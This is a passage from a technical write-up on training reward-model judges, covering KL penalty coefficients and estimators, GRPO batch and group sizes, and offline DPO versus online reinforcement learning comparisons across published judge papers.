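Only the RM-Bench difference is too large for sampling error to easily explain. Some RM-Bench samples share a prompt, so the 4,000 samples are less informative than independent ones would be. If every three samples gave only as much information as one independent sample, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, and the difference would still be about twice that.

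Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. Whitehouse and colleagues give RM-Bench scores for eight versions of the 8B pairwise judge, with different rewards, prompts and output formats. The standard version scored highest and the one without a KL penalty scored lowest, 3.6 points behind. The other six scored between 70.8 and 72.3. One of those six added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, which should make almost no difference under GRPO, yet it scored 2.6 points below the standard version. Part of the 3.6-point gap may therefore be due to luck in the standard run. The penalty probably helped a little on RM-Bench, and there is no clear evidence that it helped elsewhere.

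The entropy bonus lowered all six scores. No single drop reaches two standard errors, and all six are measured against the same run, which may have been lucky. But Whitehouse and colleagues also saw the traces become longer and more repetitive, which is more direct evidence that the extra exploration was unhelpful.

These results seem to conflict with the decision to remove the penalty at 70B. The 70B judge reached 93.3 on RewardBench and 60.0 on JudgeBench, so a judge can train well without a KL penalty, but there is no 70B run with a penalty for comparison. A larger model may be less prone to drifting into bad traces. Removing the penalty also saves about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, because the program no longer needs a 70B reference model.

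### Larger coefficients as a substitute for format rewards

By contrast, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM, a 27B pointwise judge, without a format reward. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, they instead raised the KL coefficient to preserve the format and avoid severe biases. The judge writes evaluation principles, then critiques the answers and scores them from 1 to 10. Its reward is 1 if the best answer has the highest score and −1 otherwise.

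A KL penalty can preserve the format because the reference model rarely breaks it. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's traces are malformed and that this share rises to 20% during training. The divergence is then at least 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.99), or 0.43 nats. With a coefficient of 0.001, this adds a penalty of only 0.0004. A format reward of −0.5 for malformed traces, as in Think-J, would lower the average reward by 0.095. The KL coefficient would have to be about 0.2 to lower the raw reward as much.

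The 32B Think-J judge was trained with a KL loss coefficient of 0.001, which is too small to protect the format by itself. This may help explain why the judge got so much worse when Huang and colleagues removed its format reward. But a large coefficient penalises useful changes in the reasoning along with formatting errors, so a format reward is more precise if the format is the only problem.

DeepSeek-GRM still improved with the larger coefficient. Online training raised its average score over four benchmarks from 68.8 to 69.9, and from 66.1 to 68.7 when Liu and colleagues left the judging examples out of the warm start. They did not test a smaller coefficient in these comparisons, so the gains don't show whether the larger one was best.

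Developers also use small coefficients when they train another model with a finished judge. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 100 steps with a coefficient of 0.001 and rewards from their company's own judge. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, and they found no sign of reward hacking. The penalty serves a different purpose in this setting because the reward comes from a fallible judge that the model could learn to exploit.

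Agnihotri and Kapoor's KL coefficient of 0.001 penalises divergence more strongly than the same value would in standard GRPO, because they used the loss from Dr. GRPO, which does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. For a group with a reward standard deviation of 0.433, the equivalent coefficient in standard GRPO would be 0.001/0.433, or about 0.0023.

### Estimating the divergence

Training programs estimate the KL divergence from the tokens that the judge samples. Shah and colleagues compared two common estimators, known as K1 and K3. If *ρ* is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the judge's, they are:

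$$K1 = -\ln\rho, \qquad K3 = \rho - 1 - \ln\rho$$

In the earlier example, the reference model gives verdicts A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the judge gives them 0.6 and 0.4. K1 is 0.18 when the judge samples A and −0.22 when it samples B. K3 is 0.016 for A and 0.027 for B. Both estimators average 0.02, the true divergence, when weighted by how often the judge samples each verdict. But K3 varies much less between samples and is never negative, so many developers prefer it.

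An accurate estimate of the divergence does not guarantee an accurate gradient. When the judge changes, two things happen to the expected penalty: the estimate for each trace changes, and so does the chance of sampling that trace. Programs usually account for one of these effects:

- With the penalty in the reward, the program subtracts the estimate from each trace's reward and treats it as a fixed number. Training then makes traces with large penalties less likely.
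- With the penalty in the loss, the program differentiates the estimate itself but ignores the change in which traces the judge samples. This is the usual arrangement in GRPO.

When K1 is used in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average, whatever the reference model is, and contributes only noise. In the two-verdict example, a small increase in the probability of A raises A's log-probability at a rate of 1/0.6 and lowers B's at a rate of 1/0.4. Weighted by the probabilities of A and B, these changes sum to 0.6/0.6 − 0.4/0.4 = 0.

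K3 in the loss does penalise the judge for moving away from the reference model, but not in proportion to the KL divergence in the objective. When the probability of A is 0.6, the exact KL penalty grows at a rate of 0.41 as that probability increases, and the K3 penalty grows at 0.42. At a probability of 0.9, the rates are 2.2 and 4.4, and at 0.99 they are 4.6 and 49.5. Shah and colleagues show that the K3 penalty works like a KL divergence with the judge and reference model swapped, applied token by token. It strongly penalises the judge for making a token very unlikely if the reference model uses that token often.

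The effect of a given coefficient therefore depends on the estimator. For a judge that writes only a one-token verdict and starts with an accuracy of 0.6, a coefficient of 0.1 would stop improvement at an accuracy of about 0.96 with K3 in the loss, compared with more than 0.999 under the exact penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, the choice of estimator hardly matters, because K3 would stop improvement at about 0.9996.

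### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Their results were:

| Estimator | Position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable at some coefficients |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
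| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

K1 in the reward also gave better models than K3 in the loss. With a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of its training. Llama gained more on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (4%). Shah and colleagues measured how far the models had moved and how varied their outputs were, but neither explained the difference in scores.

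Putting the same KL estimate in both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient. With Qwen and a coefficient of 0.1, this worked about as well as putting K1 in the reward, even when K3 was the estimator.

These experiments used mathematics problems, so their relevance to judges is an inference. They also used coefficients 5 to 1,000 times as large as the 0.01 and 0.001 in the judge papers. At those lower values, the penalty has less influence whatever the calculation method, so moving K1 into the reward may not bring the same advantage.

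Standard GRPO can magnify small differences in the KL penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. Suppose all eight traces in a group have correct verdicts, with whole-trace log-ratios of 4 nats for four traces and 6 nats for the others. With a coefficient of 0.001 and the penalty included in the reward, the two sets receive rewards of 0.996 and 0.994. The standard deviation is 0.001, so their advantages are +1 and −1. The 0.002 difference in penalty therefore has as much influence as the difference between right and wrong verdicts in an evenly split group.

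Shah and colleagues avoided this problem because their training methods did not divide by the standard deviation. Most of their experiments used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses, and the rest used Dr. GRPO. Developers who move the penalty into the reward should also skip this division, or apply the penalty after rescaling the verdict rewards.

Think-J uses K3, called "low_var_kl" in the verl library, in the loss. To use K1 in the reward instead, Shah and colleagues recommend setting verl's "algorithm.use_kl_in_reward" to true and "algorithm.kl_penalty" to "kl". verl has separate coefficients for the loss and the reward, and Huang and colleagues list 0.001 for both in their GRPO settings. Developers should check which penalty is switched on before changing its coefficient.

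### When a penalty helps stability

In the mathematics experiments, lower coefficients led to higher scores for both stable combinations. Shah and colleagues also trained a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs. On this task, training without a KL penalty worked better than training with a coefficient of 0.1.

The result changed when the model learned from older rollouts. Large training systems often generate text and update the model at the same time to avoid waiting, so some rollouts come from an earlier version of the model. Shah and colleagues tested this asynchronous training with the same Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number. Training became unstable without a KL penalty, but adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.005, kept it stable.

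A judge trained on fresh rollouts may therefore need little or no KL penalty, as the 70B judge of Whitehouse and colleagues suggests. If the developer later switches to asynchronous training to save time, the same coefficient may be too low.

### Signs of a poor setting

The KL coefficient in online training may be too high if groups contain both correct and incorrect verdicts but the training reward hardly rises and the divergence stays close to zero. If the verdicts in nearly every group are all correct or all incorrect, the judge has stopped improving because the rewards contain no signal, and lowering the coefficient won't fix that. A short run with a coefficient ten times lower can help confirm the cause.

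A coefficient that is too low can produce these symptoms:

- The divergence keeps rising after the training reward has levelled off.
- Traces become repetitive, or more of them lack reasoning or a readable verdict.
- Position-consistent accuracy on held-out pairs falls while the training reward rises.

A judge may need to reason differently from its reference model, so high divergence alone is not a problem. Repetition can have other causes, such as an entropy bonus. Reading a sample of traces at regular intervals helps distinguish useful changes from drift.

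For DPO, a very high beta can make the loss almost vanish before the judge's behaviour changes. In the earlier example, the judge was 1,000 times more likely to write the rejected trace than the chosen one, so training has to reach a log-ratio margin of 6.9 nats to make the two equally likely. At that point, the push is 0.033 with a beta of 0.1 but only 0.001 with a beta of 1. With a beta of 1, the training loss would be near zero, but sampled verdicts might show little improvement.

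If the DPO beta is too low, the loss keeps pushing apart traces that the judge already separates well, and the log-probabilities of both can fall as a result. If preferred traces on held-out pairs become steadily less likely and malformed traces more common, developers can try a higher beta or a stronger SFT term. Changing beta also changes the scale of the DPO loss, so they should compare settings by sampling verdicts on the same held-out pairs rather than by comparing their losses.

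## Setting batch size, samples per prompt and number of updates

Batch size is the number of trace pairs in offline training and the number of prompts in online training. Offline, the program updates the judge once per batch. Online, the judge generates several rollouts for each prompt, and the program can split these across several updates. A batch size of 64 therefore means 128 traces offline, but 512 online if the judge generates eight rollouts per prompt.

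### What the published settings count

The total offline batch size is the number of trace pairs per device times the number of devices times the number of accumulation steps, whose gradients are added together before each model update. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a study of chat models trained with DPO, used 4 pairs per device and 8 accumulation steps for a total batch of 32, so one pass over 9,000 pairs took about 281 updates.

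Huang and colleagues report 64 pairs per device for their offline judges but not the number of devices, so anyone reproducing the offline run has to guess the number of updates. Without gradient accumulation, two passes over their 9,832 examples would take about 307 updates on one device, or about 19 on the 16 GPUs they used for online training.

Both Think-J and J1 used the verl library for online training. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) specifies that the batch sizes in its own verl setup count prompts. Its batch of 256 and update batch of 64 give four updates per batch. Read the same way, the published judge settings are:

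| Judge | Batch | Traces per example | Update batch | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-J, DPO | 64 trace pairs per device | 2 | Same as batch | 2 |
| Think-J, GRPO | 1,024 prompts | 8 | 256 prompts | 10 |
| Think-J, Reinforce++ | 1,024 prompts | 4 | 1,024 prompts | 5 |
| J1, GRPO | 512 | 5 | Not reported | Not reported |

Whitehouse and colleagues don't specify whether J1's batch size of 512 counts prompts or rollouts. It probably counts prompts, because J1 samples five rollouts per prompt and 512 is not divisible by five. Each batch would then contain 2,560 rollouts. J1 puts both orders of a preference pair in the same batch, so those rollouts would cover 256 pairs.

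### The compute imbalance in Think-J

The online Think-J judge generated 9,832 × 8 × 10 = 786,560 traces during training and was updated about 384 times. One round of offline training needed two traces per example, or 19,664, and used each trace twice. Online training therefore generated 40 times as many traces and trained on 20 times as many, counting repeats. Three offline rounds would have generated about 59,000 traces.

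GRPO led DPO by one or two points in these experiments, but the two training runs used very different amounts of computation, so the result doesn't show which method would do better with the same amount. The online judge also trained on each label ten times instead of twice, so its lead could come from the extra passes as well as from fresher traces. However, giving the DPO judge 20 times as many passes over the same traces might only make it memorise them. A fairer test would train the DPO judge on about 80 newly sampled traces per example, or plot both judges' accuracy against cumulative computation.

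The same problem affects comparisons between online methods. Reinforce++ training generated about 197,000 traces, a quarter of the GRPO total, and used about 48 updates. With Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting judge still scored within a point of the GRPO judge. But the learning rate was three times as high, so this result does not isolate the effect of generating fewer traces.

J1 and EvalPlanner used the same 22,000 preference pairs and may be closer in the number of traces they generated. With five rollouts for each order of each pair, J1 would generate 220,000 traces per pass, so four passes would match EvalPlanner's 880,000.

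### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO learns nothing from a group's verdicts if all of them are right or all are wrong. With accuracy *p* and *G* independent rollouts, the probability of such a group is:

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At 80% accuracy with four rollouts, this is 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 0.41. Larger groups are less likely to be unanimous, but they leave room for fewer prompts. The next table shows both effects for a batch of 8,192 traces, the size in Think-J:

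| Rollouts per prompt | Unanimous at 80% accuracy | Unanimous at 95% accuracy | Mixed groups per batch at 80% | Mixed groups per batch at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 81% | 1,206 | 380 |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 1,101 | 371 |
| 8 | 17% | 66% | 852 | 345 |
| 16 | 3% | 44% | 498 | 287 |

Using four rollouts per group produces the most mixed groups at both accuracies, although each group contains fewer traces to compare. Moving from 4 rollouts to 16 reduces the number of mixed groups by more than half at 80% accuracy, but by only a quarter at 95%. Larger groups therefore become more worthwhile as the judge improves. They also get more use out of each label, which matters when labelled pairs are scarce.

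These figures assume that every prompt is equally difficult. Suppose the judge is right 99% of the time on half the prompts and 61% on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 80%, but 47% of groups with eight rollouts are unanimous instead of 17%. Average accuracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of how many groups will be useful.

The waste can be severe when the starting model is strong. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) trained a judge from Gemma 4 26B-A4B with GRPO, and in 78% of groups every trace chose the same answer. If all prompts were equally difficult, eight rollouts would agree that often only if the judge were about 97% accurate on each prompt. The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, so it is more likely that the prompts varied in difficulty.

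### Filtering, resampling and graded rewards

The simplest remedy is to filter the prompts before training. Sampling eight traces for each of Think-J's 9,832 examples would take about 79,000 traces, a tenth of its online total. But if the judge gets a prompt right 90% of the time, all eight traces would be correct 43% of the time, and the filter would then discard the prompt even though it could produce a mixed group on the next pass. The filtered set would also go out of date as the judge improves.

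Resampling replaces unanimous groups during training until the batch is full. If a share *z* of groups is unanimous, resampling needs 1/(1 − *z*) times as many rollouts on average. This is 1.2 times when *z* is 17% and 4.5 times when *z* is 78%. Some programs use extra prompts from the start. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* uses 384 prompts per sampling round for a batch of 256, which leaves room to discard a third of them.

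Raj and colleagues measured the effects of resampling while training a chat model. Their judge scored the answers to 70% of the prompts, and a program checked the answers to the other 30%, which were mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Resampling discarded 35% to 49% of the program-checked groups but none of the judge-scored ones. Training steps took 2.27 times as long as with the judge alone, and the intended 70:30 mixture became roughly 80:20.

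The same shift could happen when training a judge. Suppose half the prompts are mathematics, where the judge is 95% accurate, and half are chat, where it is 70% accurate. With eight rollouts per prompt, 34% of the mathematics groups are mixed, compared with 94% of the chat groups. After resampling, 26% of the training material is mathematics. Developers who want an even split need to fill a separate quota for each task.

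Another approach is to vary the number of rollouts per prompt. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a moderately difficult prompt that produces both right and wrong answers within two to four rollouts, and a harder one that the model first solves on its tenth attempt. A judge with 50% accuracy needs an average of 3 attempts to produce at least one right and one wrong verdict, compared with 5.25 at 80% accuracy and 20 at 95%. Spending more rollouts on prompts that the judge nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong can therefore use up the rollout budget quickly, and generating rollouts in stages is slower than generating them all at once.

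A graded reward can make unanimous groups useful without more sampling. The judge trained by Raj and colleagues scores the helpfulness of both answers and ranks one above the other. A correct ranking earns 4 points, minus penalties for errors in the two scores and in the strength of the ranking. A trace that chooses the right answer but is off by one point on all three numbers receives 2.8, so its advantage differs from that of a trace with no errors. The researchers do not divide by the group's standard deviation, which would magnify small differences in scores. This method requires labels for how good the answers are, as well as which is better.

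In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) train a judge to compare stories, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They multiply the reward for a correct verdict by 0.5 if the trace has low entropy, meaning that the judge was confident, and by 1.5 if it has high entropy. In a group with four confident and four uncertain traces, all correct, the average reward is 1, so the advantages are −0.5 for the confident traces and +0.5 for the uncertain ones. The group now affects training, but the update makes the confident traces less likely despite their correct verdicts. Li and colleagues intend this to prevent overfitting on patterns the judge has already mastered, but it could also make the judge less decisive on easy pairs.

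### Several updates from one batch

Think-J made four updates from each batch of 8,192 rollouts. By the fourth update, the judge had changed three times since it wrote the rollouts, so they were slightly stale.

Stale rollouts can contain errors that the judge no longer makes. Suppose the judge originally reached the right verdict in six of eight attempts, which gave each wrong trace an advantage of −1.73. After three updates on similar prompts, its accuracy might have risen to 95%, but the fourth update would still use the old traces and advantages. Clipping limits the effect of such updates but does not recalculate the advantages.

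Developers could instead generate rollouts for 256 prompts at a time and make one update from each batch. For Think-J, this would give the same total of 786,560 traces and about 384 updates, all with fresh rollouts. Training would be slower because the program would switch between generation and training four times as often, and each time some GPUs would sit idle until the longest trace finished. Raj and colleagues used one update per batch for their released chat model, with 128 prompts per batch and 16 rollouts per prompt.

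### Evidence from judges and other tasks

No published study appears to have varied the batch size for a judge while keeping its other settings fixed. There is only slightly more evidence on group size. Li and colleagues tested different numbers of rollouts for their story judge, but results on stories may not apply to a general-purpose judge. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on experiments with other tasks.

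For DPO, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends batches of 32 to 128 pairs, warning that smaller batches give noisy updates and larger ones bring diminishing returns. The chat models in *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) were trained in batches of 128 pairs for one pass over the data. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO tended to do worse in safety training as the batch grew, possibly because large batches mixed conflicting preferences. If the number of passes stayed fixed, larger batches also meant fewer updates, which could produce the same pattern.

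In online training, the best group size depends on the budget. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on mathematics with 7B models. Groups of 32 gave the lowest test loss for a given number of distinct problems, but smaller groups were better when compute was limited. This matches the arithmetic for judges, where larger groups extract more from each prompt but allow fewer prompts within the same budget.

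*GuirlVG* (2025) trained a model to locate items on a screen and got its best accuracy with a group size of 6 and a batch size of 4. Accuracy was substantially lower with a group size of 8. Larger groups should give a better estimate of the average reward, so the drop may reflect chance or another detail of the training setup. The result is weak evidence against using eight rollouts for a judge.

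Batch size also affects which learning rates are safe. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), training with a batch size of 64 collapsed when the learning rate stayed constant, although earlier work had found constant rates stable with large batches. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start and then reducing it prevented the collapse. Developers who shrink a published batch should retest the learning rate.

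*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) tested learning rates and DPO betas, but not batch sizes, on chat models from 0.6B to 14B parameters. Its results are still useful for planning trial runs. The best settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets. Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss worked poorly, and at 0.6B it picked the setting that scored worst on the chat benchmarks. Partial runs gave useful rankings after about 20% to 30% of training.

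### Choosing values on a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled prompts and can afford to generate 300,000 traces. The following procedure uses the evidence above to choose starting values, which still need testing on the judge itself:

1. Sample eight traces for each of 500 prompts, which uses 4,000 traces. Record the share of unanimous groups for each task, and the time per trace.
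2. Start with eight rollouts per prompt. Try four or five if most groups are mixed and there are plenty of labelled prompts. If most are unanimous, remove the easiest prompts before paying for groups of 16.
3. Work out the number of updates. A full run of 200,000 traces provides 25,000 groups of eight. If 40% are unanimous and the program resamples, 15,000 useful groups remain. These fill about 59 batches of 256 prompts or 117 batches of 128. The smaller batch is a reasonable first choice here, with one update per batch to keep the rollouts fresh.
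4. Run three learning rates for a quarter of the planned length, then continue the best one. This costs 3 × 50,000 + 150,000 = 300,000 traces, so shorten the runs slightly to cover the initial sample.
5. Choose between the trial runs by their verdicts on the same held-out pairs, and save versions of the judge along the way. Raj and colleagues exported their judge after step 100 and found that later versions were worse.

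For offline training with the same budget, the developer could sample 20 traces per prompt and keep up to two pairs of traces per prompt. If this produces 15,000 pairs, a batch size of 64 gives about 234 updates per pass. Trial runs can reuse the same traces, so testing another learning rate requires more training but no more generation. To compare offline and online training fairly, the developer should include generation, training and discarded rollouts in the GPU-hours for each.

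## Offline against online: the direct comparisons

A clean test would train the same base model on the same preference pairs, once offline and once online, with equal computation and tuning. Two experiments with general-purpose judges come close. In Think-J, Huang and colleagues trained judges both ways themselves. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 online on the same 22,000 preference pairs that Saha and colleagues had used to train EvalPlanner with DPO.

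### Four training methods in Think-J

Huang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same warm start on 707 traces, then trained each model on HelpSteer2-Preference in four ways. The offline judge learned from critic-written trace pairs, using DPO with an SFT term. The online judges learned from rule-based rewards through GRPO, Reinforce++ or PPO. Reinforce++ resembles GRPO but compares each reward with those from the whole batch. PPO trains a separate value model to predict rewards. The RewardBench scores were:

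| Model and method | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 90.4 | 44.7 | 76.5 | 63.4 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, warm start only | 91.8 | 67.1 | 83.0 | 64.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, offline DPO | 95.0 | 73.3 | 87.4 | 77.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, PPO | 70.4 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, Reinforce++ | 93.7 | 74.3 | 89.7 | 77.9 | 84.0 |
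| Llama-3-8B, GRPO | 93.9 | 74.3 | 90.3 | 77.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 94.4 | 56.9 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, warm start only | 89.5 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 74.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, offline DPO | 94.8 | 74.2 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 88.7 | 69.7 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Reinforce++ | 94.7 | 70.6 | 90.4 | 82.3 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 96.1 | 78.6 | 85.9 | 80.4 | 85.3 |

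Online GRPO beat offline DPO by 0.9 points on Llama and 2.0 points on Qwen. These gaps are small compared with the gains the two methods share. On Llama, the warm start added 7.7 points, and the main training added another 6.7 with DPO or 7.6 with GRPO.

The offline judge led GRPO by 1.1 points in chat on Llama and by 0.1 in reasoning on Qwen. GRPO's overall advantage on Llama came mostly from safety, where it led by 2.9 points. On Qwen, GRPO led by 4.4 points in harder chat and 2.4 in safety. Reinforce++ on Qwen scored 6.9 points above the offline judge in safety but 3.6 points below it in harder chat.

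The offline and online judges differed much more when Huang and colleagues trained Llama without a warm start. The online judge scored 13.6 points higher on safety (86.8 against 73.2), while the offline judge scored 7.6 points higher on reasoning (79.4 against 71.8). Both differences exceed four standard errors, yet the overall scores were only 1.7 points apart. A developer who needs a judge mainly for mathematics and code could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from the overall score.

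### How much of the gap could be chance

The overall RewardBench score is the plain average of the four category scores, and the categories differ in size. Chat has 358 pairs, harder chat 456, safety 740 and reasoning 1,431. If a judge has accuracy *p_i* on the *n_i* pairs in category *i*, the standard error of its overall score is:

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}}$$

For the offline Llama judge, the standard error is 0.72 points. Harder chat has only 15% of the pairs but contributes about half of the variance. The GRPO judge has a similar error, so the difference between the two has a standard error of √(0.72² + 0.72²), or about 1.0 point. The standard error of the difference is the same for the Qwen judges. GRPO's lead is therefore just under one standard error on Llama and two on Qwen.

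Errors shared by both judges would make the gaps more reliable than these figures suggest, but variation between training runs would make them less reliable.

The choice of settings also helped the online side. Huang and colleagues tested five combinations of reward weights for Qwen2.5-7B on RewardBench. The table reports the best score, 85.3. The next best was 84.5, which would reduce the lead over DPO to 1.2 points. The offline score is also the best of several variants, but their scores were closer together, from 81.7 to 83.3. The GRPO run also generated 40 times as many traces as one round of offline training (see the previous section).

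Think-J's main results give the better of the offline and online scores for each model. On a second dataset, HH-RLHF, that score is 81.1 for Llama-3-8B, while three successive rounds of offline training scored 77.3, 78.4 and 78.9. The 81.1 therefore probably comes from online training, which would put it 2.2 points ahead of the best offline round. All three comparisons favour GRPO, so a small advantage for it is more likely than none.

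### PPO and the doubtful Qwen row

PPO did far worse than the other methods on Llama, leaving the judge 3.3 points below its warm start and 10.9 below GRPO. Most of the loss was in ordinary chat, where accuracy fell from 91.8 to 70.4, while accuracy on harder chat rose from 67.1 to 75.3. In many of the harder-chat pairs, the more attractive answer is wrong, so the judge may have learned to reject attractive answers in general.

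Huang and colleagues blame the value model, which they consider unnecessary for this task and a source of instability. Another possible cause is that PPO made five passes over the data instead of ten. It may also have used fewer rollouts per prompt. The preprint doesn't give the number, but if it was one, the default in verl, PPO generated about 49,000 traces, a sixteenth as many as GRPO.

The Qwen result for PPO is unreliable. All five scores are identical to those the paper reports for plain SFT on correct traces. Two different training methods are very unlikely to match to one decimal place in every category, so one row is probably a copying error. That leaves only one trustworthy PPO result, which is not enough to rule out PPO for training judges.

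Reinforce++ scored within a point of GRPO on both Llama and Qwen, so developers who want to reduce the cost of online training could try it before switching to offline training.

### Simpler baselines and the 32B judge

Two simpler methods each matched offline DPO on only one of the two models. A scalar reward model trained on the same HelpSteer2-Preference data scored 83.9 with Llama, between the offline DPO and GRPO judges, but only 77.3 with Qwen. SFT on the verdicts alone, with no reasoning, scored 83.5 with Qwen but 54.6 with Llama. DPO and GRPO both performed well with both models.

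In the reasoning category, which method scored higher depended on the base model. The scalar reward model built on Llama scored 91.8, 14 points above the GRPO judge, while the one built on Qwen scored 61.4, 19 points below the judge.

Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with GRPO. Its RewardBench score rose from 86.5 to 90.5, its RM-Bench score from 68.3 to 79.8, and its agreement with human labels on the Auto-J test set from 59.6 to 75.8. They describe this as the best performance on all three benchmarks, but the older CompassJudger-32B scores 80.7 on Auto-J in their table. They report no offline judge at 32B, so they compare offline and online training only up to 8B.

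### J1 against EvalPlanner

The experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct cover more benchmarks. On PPE overall, the online judge scored 59.8 and the offline judge 54.1 at 8B, and they scored 69.6 and 67.9 at 70B. The next table splits PPE into its two halves. The figure after each ± is one standard error of the difference, calculated from the benchmark sizes.

| Benchmark | 8B offline | 8B online | Difference | 70B offline | 70B online | Difference |
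|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 55.5 | 60.3 | +4.8 ± 0.7 | 65.6 | 66.3 | +0.7 ± 0.7 |
| PPE, checkable | 53.0 | 59.2 | +6.2 ± 0.6 | 70.2 | 72.9 | +2.7 ± 0.6 |
| RewardBench | 83.0 | 85.7 | +2.7 ± 1.0 | 93.8 | 93.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| RM-Bench | 68.1 | 73.4 | +5.3 ± 1.0 | 82.1 | 82.7 | +0.6 ± 0.9 |
| JudgeBench | 30.2 | 42.0 | +11.8 ± 3.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 | +3.4 ± 3.7 |
| FollowBenchEval | 45.3 | 48.3 | +3.0 ± 4.9 | 65.4 | 69.3 | +3.9 ± 4.6 |

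At 8B, online training led on every benchmark, and only the FollowBenchEval difference is small enough to be sampling error. At 70B, its only clear win was on the checkable half of PPE. J1's average lead over the five benchmarks, counting PPE once, was 5.7 points at 8B and 1.8 at 70B.

Part of the 8B gap comes from the offline judge's weak results. EvalPlanner raised the 8B model's RewardBench score from 69.5 to 83.0, but the trained model scored slightly below the untrained one on both halves of PPE and on JudgeBench. J1 improved on the untrained model on all six measures. A small model may write reasoning too poor for DPO to learn much from, or what it learns may not carry over to harder questions.

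The 11.8-point gap on JudgeBench also depends on the metric, position-consistent accuracy. Averaged over the two answer orders, the 8B judges were right 50.5% of the time with offline training and 57.3% with online training. About 7 points of the gap therefore come from the online judge being better at telling the answers apart, and the rest comes from its greater consistency.

On the checkable half of PPE, the largest gains were in mathematics, at 11.0 points for the 8B judge and 4.3 for the 70B judge. This fits the training data, which included the MATH problems. Scores on graduate-level science questions rose by only 2.9 and 1.5 points.

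EvalPlanner still led J1 in three RewardBench categories. At 8B, it scored 84.0 on harder chat to J1's 80.3. At 70B, it led by 1.6 points in chat and 1.2 in reasoning. Each lead is between one and two standard errors, so they are weak evidence that offline training works better in those categories.

### What else differed between J1 and EvalPlanner

The two judges were trained on the same preference pairs, but the rest of their training differed. Whitehouse and colleagues ran tests that help rule out two of the alternative explanations at the 8B scale.

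The first difference is that J1's standard prompt asks for free reasoning instead of EvalPlanner's plan and execution. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 with a plan-and-execution prompt, it scored 58.9 on the checkable half of PPE, 85.8 on RewardBench and 44.3 on JudgeBench. These scores are close to the standard version's, so the prompt does not explain J1's lead.

J1 trained on both orders of the answers together, while EvalPlanner's DPO compared traces within one order at a time. A version of J1 trained on a single random order still led EvalPlanner by 5.3 points on the checkable half of PPE and by 6.4 on JudgeBench. This difference in training might therefore also account for up to half of the JudgeBench gap and a small part of the PPE gap.

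J1 also had no SFT warm start, unlike EvalPlanner, and it kept the hardest pairs, which EvalPlanner discarded, so it could learn from one of them if a correct rollout appeared later. The two judges may have learned from different numbers of traces. Whitehouse and colleagues tuned several of J1's settings and chose its final models by RewardBench accuracy, whereas Saha and colleagues used held-out training pairs for EvalPlanner. This favours J1 on RewardBench, but it still did not beat EvalPlanner there at 70B.

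### Training losses in CompassJudger-2

*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared four losses on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and one dataset. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote eight judgments for each example. Each judgment had to cover the user's needs and the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before giving a verdict. The researchers kept the judgments whose verdict matched the label and trained the 7B judge to imitate their reasoning. The four versions differed only in the loss on the verdict token, such as "A" or "B".

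Zhang and colleagues derive their method from the policy gradient, which is also the basis of GRPO. The policy gradient multiplies each trace's reward by the gradient of the log-probabilities of all its tokens. They keep only the verdict token's term, arguing that the reward depends on that token alone. This discards the part of the gradient that would reinforce reasoning that leads to correct verdicts. The traces also come from another model and stay fixed, so all four versions of the method are offline.

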